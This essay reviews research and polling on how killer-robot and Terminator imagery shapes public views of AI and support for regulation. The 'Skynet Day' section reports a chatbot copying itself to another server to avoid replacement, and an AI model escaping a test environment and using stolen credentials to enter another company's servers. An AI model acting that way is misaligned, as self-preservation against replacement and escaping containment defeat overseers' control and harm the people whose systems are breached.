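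Another weakness of automated scores is that they measure the emotional tone of the words, which may differ from what an article says about the future. A calm report that a professor expects AI to kill everyone might be scored as neutral, and a hopeful one about a program that finds deadly tumors as negative. Fast and Horvitz used human readers partly because ordinary sentiment analysis does not capture optimism and pessimism. A program that analyzes only text also misses the photograph above it, so Garvey and Maskal's scores are little evidence of how often editors used the Terminator.

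A later study of nearly 70,000 headlines, by Samuel, Khanna and colleagues (2025), gives a darker picture and argues that alarmist language feeds negative views of AI. According to Such Science, they classed 39.7% of the headlines as negative and about 11% as fear-inducing. Headlines are often more dramatic than the articles below them, and the study included news from after 2018, so it does not contradict the earlier results. The fear-inducing group also included a headline that called doomsday warnings a distraction from the danger AI already poses. That headline expresses a kind of fear, but it also criticizes the Terminator story, and a count of frightening headlines does not distinguish between the two.

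Fewer studies have looked at the pictures themselves. *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?* (2025) covers 818 images from articles on AI in six leading German newspapers and magazines. In 2019, people made up 44% of what the images showed, more than any other subject, and robots made up 16%. In the year after ChatGPT's release, the share for robots was 7%. The complaint that robots were everywhere was therefore exaggerated for the serious German press, but the sample contains no tabloids and covers AI news in general rather than stories about risk. The paper also cites an automated study of images from a website that collects AI news, in which robots were the most common type of image and became more common between 2015 and 2019. Nobody seems to have counted the pictures on the stories that annoyed Russell.

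### Skynet Day

In April 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* argued that such stories worked mainly as advertising for AI companies. Geoffrey Hinton had told a London audience about a chatbot that copied itself to another server to avoid being replaced, but in the test transcripts that the magazine cited, researchers had ordered the chatbot to pursue its goal at all costs. Hinton replied, much as Russell had, that an agent must survive to reach its goals. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objected that a person going to get coffee does not first try to seize the world's resources. But she warned that an AI with access to somebody's bank account could do catastrophic damage even if it was only playing a role.

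Three months later, an AI agent did break out. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its advanced models had escaped from a closed test environment to the internet and used stolen credentials to enter the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI called this an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to ABC7's *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi* (2026). Kellman and Bahr reported in *James Cameron tried to warn us* (2026) that July 22 had become known as "Skynet Day". Logan Graham, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests AI for dangerous abilities, called the escape the "first true AI safety incident". Others took it as a reason to build better defenses against AI.

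Kellman and Bahr also told readers that the films' Skynet was not at hand. Nobody died, and their account does not suggest that the model hated people or had become conscious. The incident looked much more like the danger described on the Future of Life Institute's page, where an AI with no body does harm through an internet connection. The incident does not settle whether Hinton or Mitchell is right about self-preservation, but either way, Hugging Face had an intruder in its servers, and a company that tests such systems has to contain them.

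The nickname used the film's most useful part, the computer, and left out the android. Opponents of regulation still preferred to invoke the android. In September 2026 the columnist Steven Greenhut wrote *Terminators aren’t coming for us yet, so chill over AI* for the R Street Institute. He did not call the danger imaginary, and he cited a British group's count of 1,664 incidents that year in which people had lost control of an AI system. He said the group's report read like a scene from the film just before Skynet wakes up. He also quoted Bengio, who in 2019 had thought superintelligent AI was very far off but now said that AI systems already had the hacking skills and persuasive powers to do serious harm.

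Greenhut nevertheless opposed new rules. He argued that legislators who struggle to reform the computers at a motor vehicle department cannot control systems that even their makers do not understand, and that "the robots won't care anyway". This is a reasonable objection to laws that tell engineers how to build a safe model, but a weaker one to disclosure and testing rules, which apply to companies. Officials can require a company to report a break-in without understanding how its model works, and penalties for failing to report give the company a reason to comply.

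## Do images of killer robots change what people want from government?

Images of killer robots probably don't change what people want from government very much. In the most direct experiment, pictures of the Terminator had no measurable effect of their own on Americans' support for AI. In another survey, people disliked autonomous weapons about as much under a technical name as under the name "killer robots". Science fiction may matter more to its keenest fans. But nearly all of these studies measure worry, or support for AI in general, and hardly any cover disclosure, testing or licensing.

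### A ban on one kind of weapon

In one campaign, killer robots were the subject and not just the illustration. In July 2015, six months after its letter on AI research, the Future of Life Institute released a second open letter at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. AI and robotics researchers, joined by Hawking, Musk and Steve Wozniak, asked for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". Their example was an armed quadcopter that searches for people who fit a description and kills them. The letter excluded cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones, because a person chooses their targets.

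The signers worried mainly that such weapons would be cheap. Unlike nuclear bombs, autonomous weapons would not need materials that are hard to get, so the signers expected that once one major power built them, others would follow. The weapons would then reach terrorists and dictators through the black market and become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". The signers also feared that the public would turn against AI as a whole. The letter treats the weapons as dangerous because they would obey their owners, not because they might rebel.

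In November 2017, the institute and Stuart Russell tried to make the same point with a short film, *Slaughterbots*, which they showed at the United Nations in Geneva. In the film, an executive on stage demonstrates a palm-sized drone that recognizes a face, flies at a dummy's forehead and sets off a small explosive charge. Fictional news reports then show unknown attackers using swarms of these drones to kill politicians and student activists. At the end, Russell says the film combines technologies that already exist.

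The film's makers wanted to frighten people, and they did so without showing a skeletal metal robot or a self-aware computer. Paul Scharre, who had helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, objected that the plot depended on governments mass-producing such drones, failing to keep them from terrorists and finding no defense against them. Russell and his colleagues stood by the scenario. Millions of people watched the film online, but the number of views does not measure whether it changed anyone's mind.

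The campaigners have not won their ban. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. When they met in Geneva in November 2026, seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed opening negotiations on a set of rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda. The United States then proposed five years of discussion about optional guidelines, NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports.

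Russia also refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). On November 21, the delegates announced that they would instead "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. It may be binding or optional.

Two European Union diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel, like Russia and the United States, had resisted binding rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*). Countries that wanted a treaty softened their demands in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing. The International Committee of the Red Cross had asked for binding rules within a year, with support from the UN secretary-general and Pope Leo. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained that governments were still just talking "for the 14th year".

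Campaigners say most countries supported work toward a treaty, but a consensus rule meant that majority support was not enough. The deadlock is therefore poor evidence that the public doesn't care about autonomous weapons, and a treaty would not have proved that *Slaughterbots* had persuaded anyone. Researchers have to ask people directly to find out how frightening names and pictures affect their opinions.

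### Does the name frighten people?

Many people who work on autonomous weapons assume that films have shaped the debate. In a book quoted by ICDS (2018), an Estonian defense institute, Scharre wrote that he was continually struck by the influence of the Terminator films. He wondered whether anyone would fear autonomous weapons if James Cameron had never made those films. When the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in 2013, the lawyer Gregory McNeal, who opposed a ban, wrote in Forbes that the campaign's supporters relied on scare tactics and that the "killer robots" label was central to those tactics.

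Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested that accusation a few months later and described the result on the blog Duck of Minerva. The polling company YouGov put her questions to 1,000 Americans. Half read about autonomous "weapons" in dry military language, and the other half read about "lethal robots". Another question asked about a campaign to ban the weapons, and only half of the respondents saw a version that included the name "Killer Robots".

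Overall, 55% opposed the weapons, including 39% who strongly opposed them. The wording made almost no difference to these figures, and a majority supported a ban campaign under either name. Carpenter had also wondered whether the comic-book name would make people take the subject less seriously, as Anders Sandberg had feared the Terminator pictures would, but she found no sign of that.

Carpenter could easily have missed a rise in opposition of three or four points caused by the name. With 500 people in each half, the margin of error is about 4.5 points for each group and more than 6 for the difference between them. But an effect that small would not explain why a majority opposed the weapons. Campaigners told her that they had chosen the name mainly to attract the press, and she thought it had worked.

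Carpenter and her colleague Kevin Young then asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular science fiction films and series, including several with killer robots, they had seen. Half answered before giving an opinion on autonomous weapons, and half answered afterward. If being reminded of such films makes people more hostile to the weapons, those asked about the films first should have been more opposed.

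According to the researchers' account in Good Authority, the reminder did not make the sample as a whole more opposed to the weapons. The "killer robots" name again had no significant effect, though this result may come from a closer analysis of Carpenter's earlier survey rather than an independent test. Young and Carpenter did find that people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and that the reminder made them even more opposed.

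The link between viewing and opposition is a correlation, since people choose their own films and someone who already distrusts machines may enjoy watching them go wrong. The effect of the reminder is better evidence because the reminder was assigned at random. But the effect appeared only among the most devoted fans, a small part of the sample, so the experiment would be worth repeating with more of them.

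Young and Carpenter also asked people to explain their views. Few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral, philosophical or tactical reasons for not letting a machine decide to kill. Young and Carpenter concluded that Americans mostly fear the weapons themselves. That is plausible, but the explanations don't prove it, because people often don't know where their opinions came from. Someone could become uneasy about such weapons after seeing a film as a teenager and, decades later, defend that unease with an argument about human dignity.

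### When the question supplies a reason

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, doubted that asking people about autonomous weapons without giving any context measured very stable opinions. He gave people different scenarios and found that support for the weapons rose when he presented them as more necessary (*Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, Duck of Minerva, 2016).

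Carpenter replied in *how not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that all of his scenarios favored the weapons. She wrote that he would have been the first to object if she had described weapons that turned on their masters or slaughtered civilians. She argued that the best way to measure what people think is to ask them a plain question.

Their dispute also had legal stakes, because a long-standing clause in the law of war refers to "the dictates of public conscience", and supporters of a ban cite polls as evidence of what those dictates are. Carpenter's plain question seems fairer for this purpose. But Horowitz's result is a better guide to what would happen in a real political fight, where a government that wants the weapons will tell voters that it needs them. *Slaughterbots* gives voters a reason to oppose the weapons.

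Results like Horowitz's may not generalize. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* notes that such experiments have used mostly American respondents and have often described the targets as terrorists, which may raise approval. Even so, the experiments suggest that people respond to a weapon's purpose, whereas changing its name in Carpenter's survey had almost no effect.

### Pictures of the Terminator

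The weapons studies can't show how a picture of the Terminator affects readers when it only illustrates a story about AI in general. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues tested this in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021), using a representative sample of 1,936 American adults in March 2020. Everyone read a short definition of AI, accompanied by randomly assigned text and pictures.

One text said that, according to some, AI could make people safer and solve many of the world's problems. Another warned that AI "could spell the end of humanity", very close to what Hawking told the BBC in 2014. Some people read both texts and some read neither. One group saw pictures of an Amazon Echo and the Siri logo, another saw two friendly household robots, and a third saw a Terminator with the Skynet logo and Ultron, the robot villain of an *Avengers* film. A fourth group saw no pictures.

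The researchers then asked how much people supported the development of AI, public funding for AI research and a total ban on AI. They reversed the scores for the ban question and averaged all three into a score from 0 to 4, where 4 is the strongest support for AI and 2 is neutral.

The pictures had no significant effect by themselves and accounted for about 0.2% of the variation in people's scores. Each group had about 500 people, so a shift of a fifth of a point would probably have shown up.

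The texts had a slightly larger effect. People who read the hopeful text averaged 2.59, and people who read the frightening one averaged 2.41. That difference is equivalent to 18 in every 100 people moving one step on all three questions, for instance from "neither support nor oppose" to "somewhat support". Neither group differed significantly from people who read no extra text, who averaged 2.50.

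Pictures did seem to matter in combination with text. The average was highest, at 2.70, among people who saw the hopeful text with pictures of the Echo and Siri, and lowest, at 2.22, among those who saw the frightening text with pictures of the Terminator and Ultron. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that a picture may have little meaning without text to guide how people interpret it. If so, a picture of the Terminator could strengthen the warning in a story about Hawking but might have no effect above a story about a medical breakthrough.

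The gap of about half a point is between the two most extreme of 16 combinations of text and picture, with only about 120 people in each, and comparing extremes tends to exaggerate differences. It also mixes the effect of the picture with the effect of the text. The combination people saw explained about 1% of the variation in scores. Even the people who saw Skynet and read about the end of humanity were, on average, just on the favorable side of neutral.

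A more basic limitation is that the score does not directly measure support for regulation. It combines a question about a total ban with two questions about whether AI should go ahead and get public money. A person can want the government to fund AI research and also to make companies test their products, while someone who opposes AI may have no faith in regulators. The pictures' lack of effect and the texts' small effect therefore don't show whether seeing a Terminator makes people more likely to favor licenses.

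### Students and mood-reading software

A whole news article might have a stronger effect than a sentence or two. In *From Skynet to Siri*, a master's thesis at the University of Delaware, Obozintsev (2018) tested one on 176 students. The article, from The New York Times, described software that recognizes people's emotions. Obozintsev edited it into four versions, which covered the benefits (such as better medical treatment), the dangers, both, or neither.

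The frightening version did not make students more worried about AI, less convinced that it was safe or more likely to think machines might one day control people. The only effect was that combining the benefits and dangers changed how hopeful and enthusiastic students felt. Obozintsev thought admitting the dangers might have made the benefits more believable. But she tested about a dozen outcomes in three ways each, and one or two of that many tests will usually look significant by chance.

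The absence of other effects isn't very informative either. Only about 44 students received each version, and nobody checked whether they had read it. The dangers in the article were also rather mild, such as an insurer raising the fees of customers who showed signs of depression, or an employer giving bored workers more to do. Students who weren't worried by these might react differently to a story about a machine that resists being switched off.

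When Obozintsev asked the students to say in their own words what AI made them think of, most described a threat to humanity, whichever version of the article they had read. Their answers included "Robot apocalypse" and "Skynet / The Terminator movies". The article was about mood-reading software, so they had plainly got these ideas elsewhere.

All of these experiments share a problem, which is that nearly every adult in America has already absorbed some version of the killer robot story, including the people in the comparison group who see no picture. Another image of the Terminator may have no effect because earlier ones have already shaped people's views. The experiments are therefore good evidence about the effect of one more news photograph, but weak evidence about the effect of forty years of films. They can't answer Scharre's question about a world without the Terminator because there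 is no comparison group that grew up without the story.

### People who watch a lot of science fiction

One way around the problem is to compare how opinions change among people who watch a lot of science fiction and people who watch little. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) makes this comparison using the sample from the picture experiment. About six months later, 1,205 of the same people answered the same three questions about AI again.

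In the first round, respondents also said what first came to mind when they thought about AI. The most common answer was robots, given by 554 people (29%). About 13% mentioned a danger, such as surveillance, lost jobs or machines taking over the world. Another 11% mentioned science fiction, but only 35 people in the whole sample (under 2%) named the Terminator or Skynet, although many of those who said "robots" may have had a film robot in mind.

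People whose first thought was a danger scored about a quarter of a point lower on support for AI than otherwise similar people. Those who first thought of a film or series did not score noticeably lower, so people can apparently think of a fictional AI first and still support government funding for AI research.

How much science fiction people watched was also not significantly linked to their support for AI in March, or to how that support changed by the autumn. Following technology news was linked to support. People who followed it nearly every day became about 0.3 points more favorable than people who hardly followed it, which the researchers attribute to mostly positive news coverage. This is still a correlation, but it is more convincing than one from a single survey because the study tracked the same people over time.

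Science fiction did make a difference in combination with other habits. Among people who talk about technology nearly every day but rarely follow news about it, the researchers' model predicts that the heaviest science fiction viewers are about 0.75 points less favorable to AI than the lightest viewers. Among those who also follow technology news nearly every day, the gap is about 0.2 points. Perhaps friends who have seen the same films reinforce one another's fears, and news about real products weakens those fears. But few people can talk about technology every day and ignore the news about it, and all the combinations together explained less than 1% of the differences in opinion.

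Two other surveys show how familiar the frightening stories are. In *Scary Robots* (2019), Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal asked a representative sample of more than a thousand British adults about eight common visions of AI, four hopeful and four grim. Only two, easier lives and longer lives, caused more excitement than concern. A quarter of respondents thought AI meant robots. In 2022, Karim Nader and colleagues ran focus groups and an online survey of Americans. People who thought films and series portray AI realistically were more likely to picture it as an apocalyptic robot or an emotional partner than as a tool for surveillance or a threat to jobs.

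These results fit the theory that fiction shapes what people expect from AI. They fit the reverse equally well, since a person who already expects a robot uprising will find a film about one realistic. The British figures show that people were anxious in a country where the Terminator was famous, but they don't show that the character caused the anxiety. Neither finding shows which rules anxious people would want.

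### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics such as Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni had complained that dramatic stories about AI distracted people from nearer problems. That claim is easier to test than the influence of a lifetime of films. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. They registered their plans in advance so that they could not pick a convenient analysis afterward. Participants lived in the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a research program of Zurich's universities.

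Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, described its present effects on society, or praised its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophic risks, but not less concerned about current harms such as biased software, which worried them much more to begin with. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

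This study, with 10,800 participants, is much stronger evidence than the student experiment, and it counts heavily against the idea that frightened readers cannot worry about anything else. It also shows that headlines about catastrophe can raise fear of catastrophe. But that increase may fade within days, and it does not necessarily mean that readers want a law.

Institutions may also behave differently from readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's finding is evidence against a simple version of the distraction argument, but says the finding does not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

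Some campaigners have concluded that talk of extinction is not very useful. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that it has not led to sustained public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and cannot connect human extinction with their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern rose when messages dealt with lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health. Several of them work for organizations that try to mobilize the public or influence policy, so they know the problem well but also have an interest in the answer.

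Their advice agrees with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that present harms worry people more. Following it may also change what people ask the government to do. A voter who worries about losing a job to AI might want retraining or limits on automation, while the early advocates wanted inspections of the most powerful systems. A campaign could raise concern about AI and still build little support for the rules that Altman and Musk had proposed.

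## Did the public want AI regulated before ChatGPT?

Years before OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, most Americans who had an opinion wanted AI to be regulated. In an April 2017 poll, 71% supported national rules and 14% opposed them. But many people had no opinion or a weak one, and support was lower when pollsters asked about a federal agency. Between 2015 and early 2023, many more people heard of AI, and more of them worried that it threatened humanity's survival. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good stayed at about four in ten.

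### The same questions in 2015 and 2023

The longest series of polls comes from Monmouth University, which telephoned 1,005 American adults between March 30 and April 2, 2015, and asked 805 adults many of the same questions in late January 2023. Both polls asked whether AI would do society more good than harm, more harm than good, or about as much of each. The polling company Cambridge Reports had asked the same question in 1987.

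Neither poll was ideally timed. The first came four months after Hawking's BBC interview and a few weeks after Altman's proposals, so it doesn't show what people thought before the warnings. The second came two months after ChatGPT's release, when 60% of Americans had already heard of such products.

| Answer | 1987 | April 2015 | January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have heard of AI | not asked | 70% | 91% |
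| Have heard a lot about recent developments | not asked | 12% | 35% |
| AI would do more good than harm | 20% | 11% | 9% |
| About equal amounts of harm and good | 29% | 43% | 46% |
| AI would do more harm than good | 39% | 42% | 41% |
| Thinking machines would hurt jobs and the economy | not asked | 72% | 73% |
| Very or somewhat worried about a threat to human existence | not asked | 44% | 55% |
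| Armed drones that decide which buildings to attack: good idea | not asked | 40% | 34% |
| The same drones: bad idea | not asked | 54% | 63% |

The share of people who expected more harm than good barely changed in 36 years. The share who expected more good than harm fell, almost entirely before 2015, while the share who answered "about equal" grew. The three answers add up to only 88% in 1987, so more people probably had no opinion then.

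Monmouth University gives margins of error of 3.1 points for 2015 and 5.7 for 2023. For changes between those two polls, the rule for comparing polls gives:

margin for the change = √(3.1² + 5.7²) = √42.1 ≈ 6.5

Worry about human existence rose by 11 points, well over the 6.5-point margin of error, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. Support for the armed drones fell by 6 points, just inside the margin, so the drop could be due to chance.

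The two published margins are not quite comparable, because Monmouth allowed for the effects of weighting in 2023 but not in 2015. Without that allowance, the 2023 margin for 805 people would have been about 3.5 points, so the allowance made it about 1.65 times larger. If the same applied in 2015, that year's margin would be 5.1 points and the margin for the change about 7.6. The rise in worry would still exceed that margin, and the drop in support for the drones would still be within it. The share who called the drones a bad idea rose by 9 points, which exceeds the margin under either calculation. Opinion probably did turn somewhat against such weapons, but the evidence is weak because it relies on the more favorable of two figures from one question.

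Some of the 11-point rise may also come from the order of the questions. In 2015, the question about human existence followed a list of possible uses of AI. In 2023, people had also just answered questions about ChatGPT, students using it to cheat, and a federal agency to control AI, which may have made them more anxious. The question about harm and good came before all of these in 2023, in the same place as in 2015, and its results hardly changed.

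It is also unclear whether news about AI caused the worry. In both years, people who had heard a lot about AI were about as worried as people who had heard little. But differences in education may hide an effect. In 2015, college graduates were more likely to have heard a lot about AI than people with no more than a high school education, but less likely to be worried (28% compared with 54%).

Other fears about AI fell in the year before ChatGPT appeared. MITRE (2023), a nonprofit that does research for the US government, commissioned the Harris Poll to survey about 2,000 adults online in October 2021 and again on November 3 to 7, 2022. The share concerned about a lack of transparency fell from 79% to 69%, and the share concerned about AI in charge of water, power or gas supplies fell from 77% to 63%. These fears are different from fear of extinction, but their decline suggests that alarm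 about AI did not rise steadily before ChatGPT.

### Broad support from people who knew little

The polling company Morning Consult asked about AI regulation in April 2017, which Monmouth had not done in 2015. Its poll put 39 questions on AI to 2,200 adults. Two days after the results came out, Scherer (2017), the lawyer who had proposed a safety certificate for AI the year before, examined them in *Poll Shows Strong Support for AI Regulation Though Respondents Admit Limited Knowledge*.

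The poll found that 71% supported national regulation of AI and 14% opposed it. For international regulation, 67% were in favor and 16% opposed, according to *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list of polls by the research group AI Impacts. Musk gave his speech to the governors three months later, so it can't have created this majority.

Republicans and Democrats supported national rules almost equally, at 74% and 73%, compared with 62% of independents. Support also varied little by income and education. Women were somewhat more favorable than men, by 75% to 67%, and Republican women were among the most supportive groups, at 80%.

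Scherer thought this support was broad but not especially deep. Only 37% of respondents strongly supported national rules, which he considered too few to make AI a campaign issue soon. When asked how much they had seen, read or heard about AI, 21% answered "nothing at all" and 27% "not much". He concluded that support could rise or fall quickly, and that one major book, documentary or news story might turn undecided people into firm supporters. His example was Ralph Nader's book on unsafe cars, which helped bring national regulation to the American auto industry in the 1960s.

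Other answers in the poll also call for caution. When told that robots can cause mass unemployment, 31% said this made them more likely to support AI research. Some may have wanted research into preventing it, but others were perhaps clicking without much thought. AI Impacts describes the regulation results as agreement that there should be such rules, and if the question was worded that way, it would invite acquiescence bias. Subtracting the full 12 points that Cruz and colleagues measured on their lower-quality panel still leaves 59% in favor, so the bias could have inflated the majority but is unlikely to have created it.

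Scherer also suspected that people who knew AI better would be less keen to regulate it. The MITRE poll is evidence against this. In November 2022, 82% of the public agreed that "AI should be regulated to ensure adequate consumer protection", compared with 91% of a separate group of 200 people who worked in technology and followed it closely. The statement is easy to accept, since few people oppose adequate protection, but the technology group still accepted it more often than the public did.

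His forecast about laws was better. He thought the United States was unlikely to regulate AI for at least four years, partly because the treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, had dismissed its effect on jobs. When MITRE ran its poll more than five years later, the White House had published only a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles without legal force, and 28% of Americans had heard of it. California had acted earlier, with its 2019 rule on bots that pose as people.

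Scherer also doubted that AI regulation would become a priority in Europe. Binding rules were as far off as he expected, but European officials cared more about them than he had thought. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, almost exactly four years after he wrote. The law was still awaiting passage in December 2023, when the AI Policy Institute's *Voters Support Bringing EU-Style AI Regulations to the US* asked Americans what they thought of it.

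### When four in ten had no view

In May 2018, a year after the Morning Consult poll, Brookings asked 1,535 internet users whether government officials should regulate AI. Only 42% said yes, 29 points fewer than in the Morning Consult poll.

Opposition, however, was only 3 points higher in the Brookings poll, at 17%. Nearly all the difference in support came from the share of people without an opinion, which was 15% in the Morning Consult poll and 41% in the Brookings poll, where it includes those who skipped the question. Among people who took a side, 84% favored regulation in the Morning Consult poll and 71% in the Brookings poll. The two organizations used different wording and samples, so even this smaller gap is poor evidence that anyone changed their mind. The Brookings result does suggest that many of the 71% who supported regulation in the 2017 Morning Consult poll had no settled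 view and might have chosen "don't know" in another poll.

People found it much easier to answer questions about regulating self-driving cars, which they could picture, than about regulating AI in general. When the same Brookings researcher, Darrell West, used the same online platform to ask about self-driving cars in July 2018, 54% wanted the government to regulate them "very much" and another 26% "somewhat", while only 11% had no opinion. The answer choices differed between the two surveys, which may account for part of the contrast.

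In June 2018 the political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, surveyed 2,000 American adults and asked some of them which products used AI. Zhang and Dafoe (2019) report in *Artificial Intelligence* that most picked virtual assistants (63%), social robots (64%) and driverless cars (56%). Fewer than half picked Google Search, Google Translate, Netflix recommendations or Facebook's photo tagging, although all of these used AI. Someone who favored regulating AI in 2018 was therefore probably thinking of robots or virtual assistants, and might not have expected a law to cover search engines.

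Few people knew what rules already existed. In September 2021, 37% of adults thought AI was well regulated, 37% thought it was not, and 26% had no opinion, according to Morning Consult's *A Perspective of Americans' Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The United States had hardly any laws written for AI at the time. Support for more rules might have been higher if everyone had known that.

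### Careful management, but by whom?

Zhang and Dafoe took their best-known question from Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey. In 2017 its interviewers asked almost 28,000 Europeans whether they agreed that robots and AI "are technologies that require careful management", and 88% did. In the American survey, 82% agreed and 6% disagreed. Zhang and Dafoe also asked random groups about AI, robots or both to test whether mentioning robots mattered. The results hardly differed, which fits Carpenter's finding that the name "killer robots" had little effect on opinions of weapons.

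Europeans agreed almost everywhere, but more strongly in some countries than in others. In Cyprus 67% totally agreed, compared with 43% in Austria, according to GovAI's *Appendix C*. As in America, many knew little about AI. Fewer than half of EU residents had heard, read or seen anything about it in the previous year, and only 9% of Britons in another 2017 survey had heard of machine learning, according to GovAI's *General attitudes toward AI*.

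These figures are weak evidence for a claim about regulation. Almost everyone would agree that a powerful technology needs careful management, and a company can manage its own products carefully without any law. MIT Technology Review's *Americans want to regulate AI but don't trust anyone to do it* (2019) nevertheless reported that Americans "overwhelmingly agree" that AI "should be regulated". A question in Edelman's *Respondents See Benefits but Think AI Will Benefit the Wealthy* (2019) did mention regulation, and 60% of the public called it critical to the safe development of AI.

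The second half of the magazine's headline had better support. Zhang and Dafoe asked people how much confidence they had in various organizations to manage AI in the public's interest. Only 26% had a fair amount or a great deal of confidence in the federal government, compared with 41% for technology companies as a group, though Facebook ranked last of all the organizations. A person who wanted AI carefully managed in 2018 was more likely to trust the industry to do it than the government, which would have to write the rules Altman and Musk had asked for.

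The public also worried about different dangers than those two men did. Respondents rated 15 possible global risks, and they considered harm from AI within ten years among the less likely and less severe, well behind extreme weather and cyberattacks. When they rated problems with AI specifically, they put privacy, surveillance, cyberattacks and fake content at the top. They rated an AI failure that kills at least a tenth of humanity among the least likely. They may have expected the worst to come more than ten years out, since 12% thought that machines able to do almost all human work would be "extremely bad", possibly to the point of human extinction.

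The careful-management question is a better measure of change, because pollsters repeated it. Dreksler, McCaffary and colleagues, in *Preliminary Survey Results*, put it to 4,000 Americans in January and February 2023. They calculated that 83% had agreed in 2018. In 2023, 91% did, and the share who "totally" agreed had risen from 52% to 71%. In Europe, the share who totally agreed rose from 53% to 68%. Dreksler and colleagues acknowledge that the statement invites people to agree, but that was equally true in 2018. "Don't know" answers in America fell by 6 points, so much of the 8-point rise there probably came from people who had previously had no view. The larger change was in how strongly people agreed, but two surveys are too few to show how much of that change came after ChatGPT's release.

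### An agency, and a split between the parties

In January 2023 Monmouth added a question about a policy closer to what the early advocates wanted. It asked whether people favored a federal agency to regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the approval of drugs and medical devices, and 55% were in favor and 41% against. The comparison suggests licensing, though respondents may have noticed only the word "agency".

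Brookings had asked a similar question in June 2018, about a Federal Robotics Commission to regulate the development and use of robots, and found 32% in favor, 29% against and 39% undecided. The last column leaves out people with no opinion to make the four results easier to compare.

| Question | For | Against | No opinion | For, among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National regulation of AI (Morning Consult, April 2017) | 71% | 14% | 15% | 84% |
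| Government officials should regulate AI (Brookings, May 2018) | 42% | 17% | 41% | 71% |
| A Federal Robotics Commission (Brookings, June 2018) | 32% | 29% | 39% | 52% |
| A federal agency for AI, similar to the FDA (Monmouth, January 2023) | 55% | 41% | 4% | 57% |

Among people who took a side, only a narrow majority supported each agency proposal, while a large majority supported regulation in general. People seem to like rules more than a new body to enforce them. The two Brookings polls are the best evidence of this, because the same organization ran them a month apart on the same platform, although one concerned AI and the other robots. The size of the difference is uncertain, since survey methods also affect results a great deal. For example, an online poll by the research group Rethink Priorities in April 2023 found 70% in favor of an FDA-style agency, using almost the same wording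 as Monmouth's question.

In the Monmouth poll, 76% of adults under 35 favored the agency, compared with just under half of older people. Yet the young were the least worried about AI threatening human existence, at 46%, compared with 61% of those aged 55 and over. Fear of extinction therefore can't be the main reason people wanted an agency.

The results differ from 2017 mainly among Republicans. Monmouth found 36% of them in favor, compared with the 74% who had supported national regulation in the Morning Consult poll. Among Democrats, the figures were 70% and 73%. Republicans made up 27% of Monmouth's sample. If they had been as favorable as in 2017, total support would have been about 65%, so they account for roughly 10 of the 16 points between the two polls. Monmouth's sample had only about 220 Republicans, which gives a margin of error of around 11 points, but the 38-point difference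 is far larger than that.

Wording probably explains much of it, because in other polls from the same period the size of the party gap depended on the question. For *AI and Human Enhancement* (2022), Rainie, Funk and colleagues asked a random sample of 10,260 adults in November 2021 about six technologies, including driverless cars and brain implants. One question was whether people worried more that the government would go too far in regulating each technology or not far enough. On average, 61% of Republicans feared too much regulation and 64% of Democrats too little, according to NHPR's *Here's how Americans view facial recognition and driverless cars* (2022). Yet in the same survey, 87% said driverless cars should meet higher testing standards than ordinary cars, which is possible only if most Republicans agreed. The parties also agreed in MITRE's poll a year later, in which 94% of Republicans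 and 93% of Democrats said protection from unsafe or ineffective systems was important.

Republicans in these polls wanted safe products about as much as Democrats did, but were more suspicious of the government that would have to require them. Yet the 2017 question also mentioned regulation, and Republicans supported it. One difference is that Donald Trump was president then, while Joe Biden was president in 2021 and 2023. People tend to trust the government more when their own party runs it. The FDA had also become more controversial since 2017, after its decisions on Covid vaccines. To separate these explanations, a pollster would have needed to ask the 2017 question again under Biden, or the FDA question under Trump.

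## How has opinion changed since 2023, and what changed it?

Americans have become more worried about AI since early 2023 and more supportive of regulating it. In YouGov polls, the share who wanted more regulation of the AI industry rose from 58% in February 2023 to 72% in September 2024, and other polls suggest a further small rise since then. Worry rose sharply between December 2022 and August 2023 and then hardly changed, while fear for jobs grew later. No study isolates the cause of the rise in support for regulation. The timing best fits the spread of chatbots and the public warnings of 2023, which came at almost the same time, and fear for jobs may have increased support since.

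### Stricter rules for the AI industry

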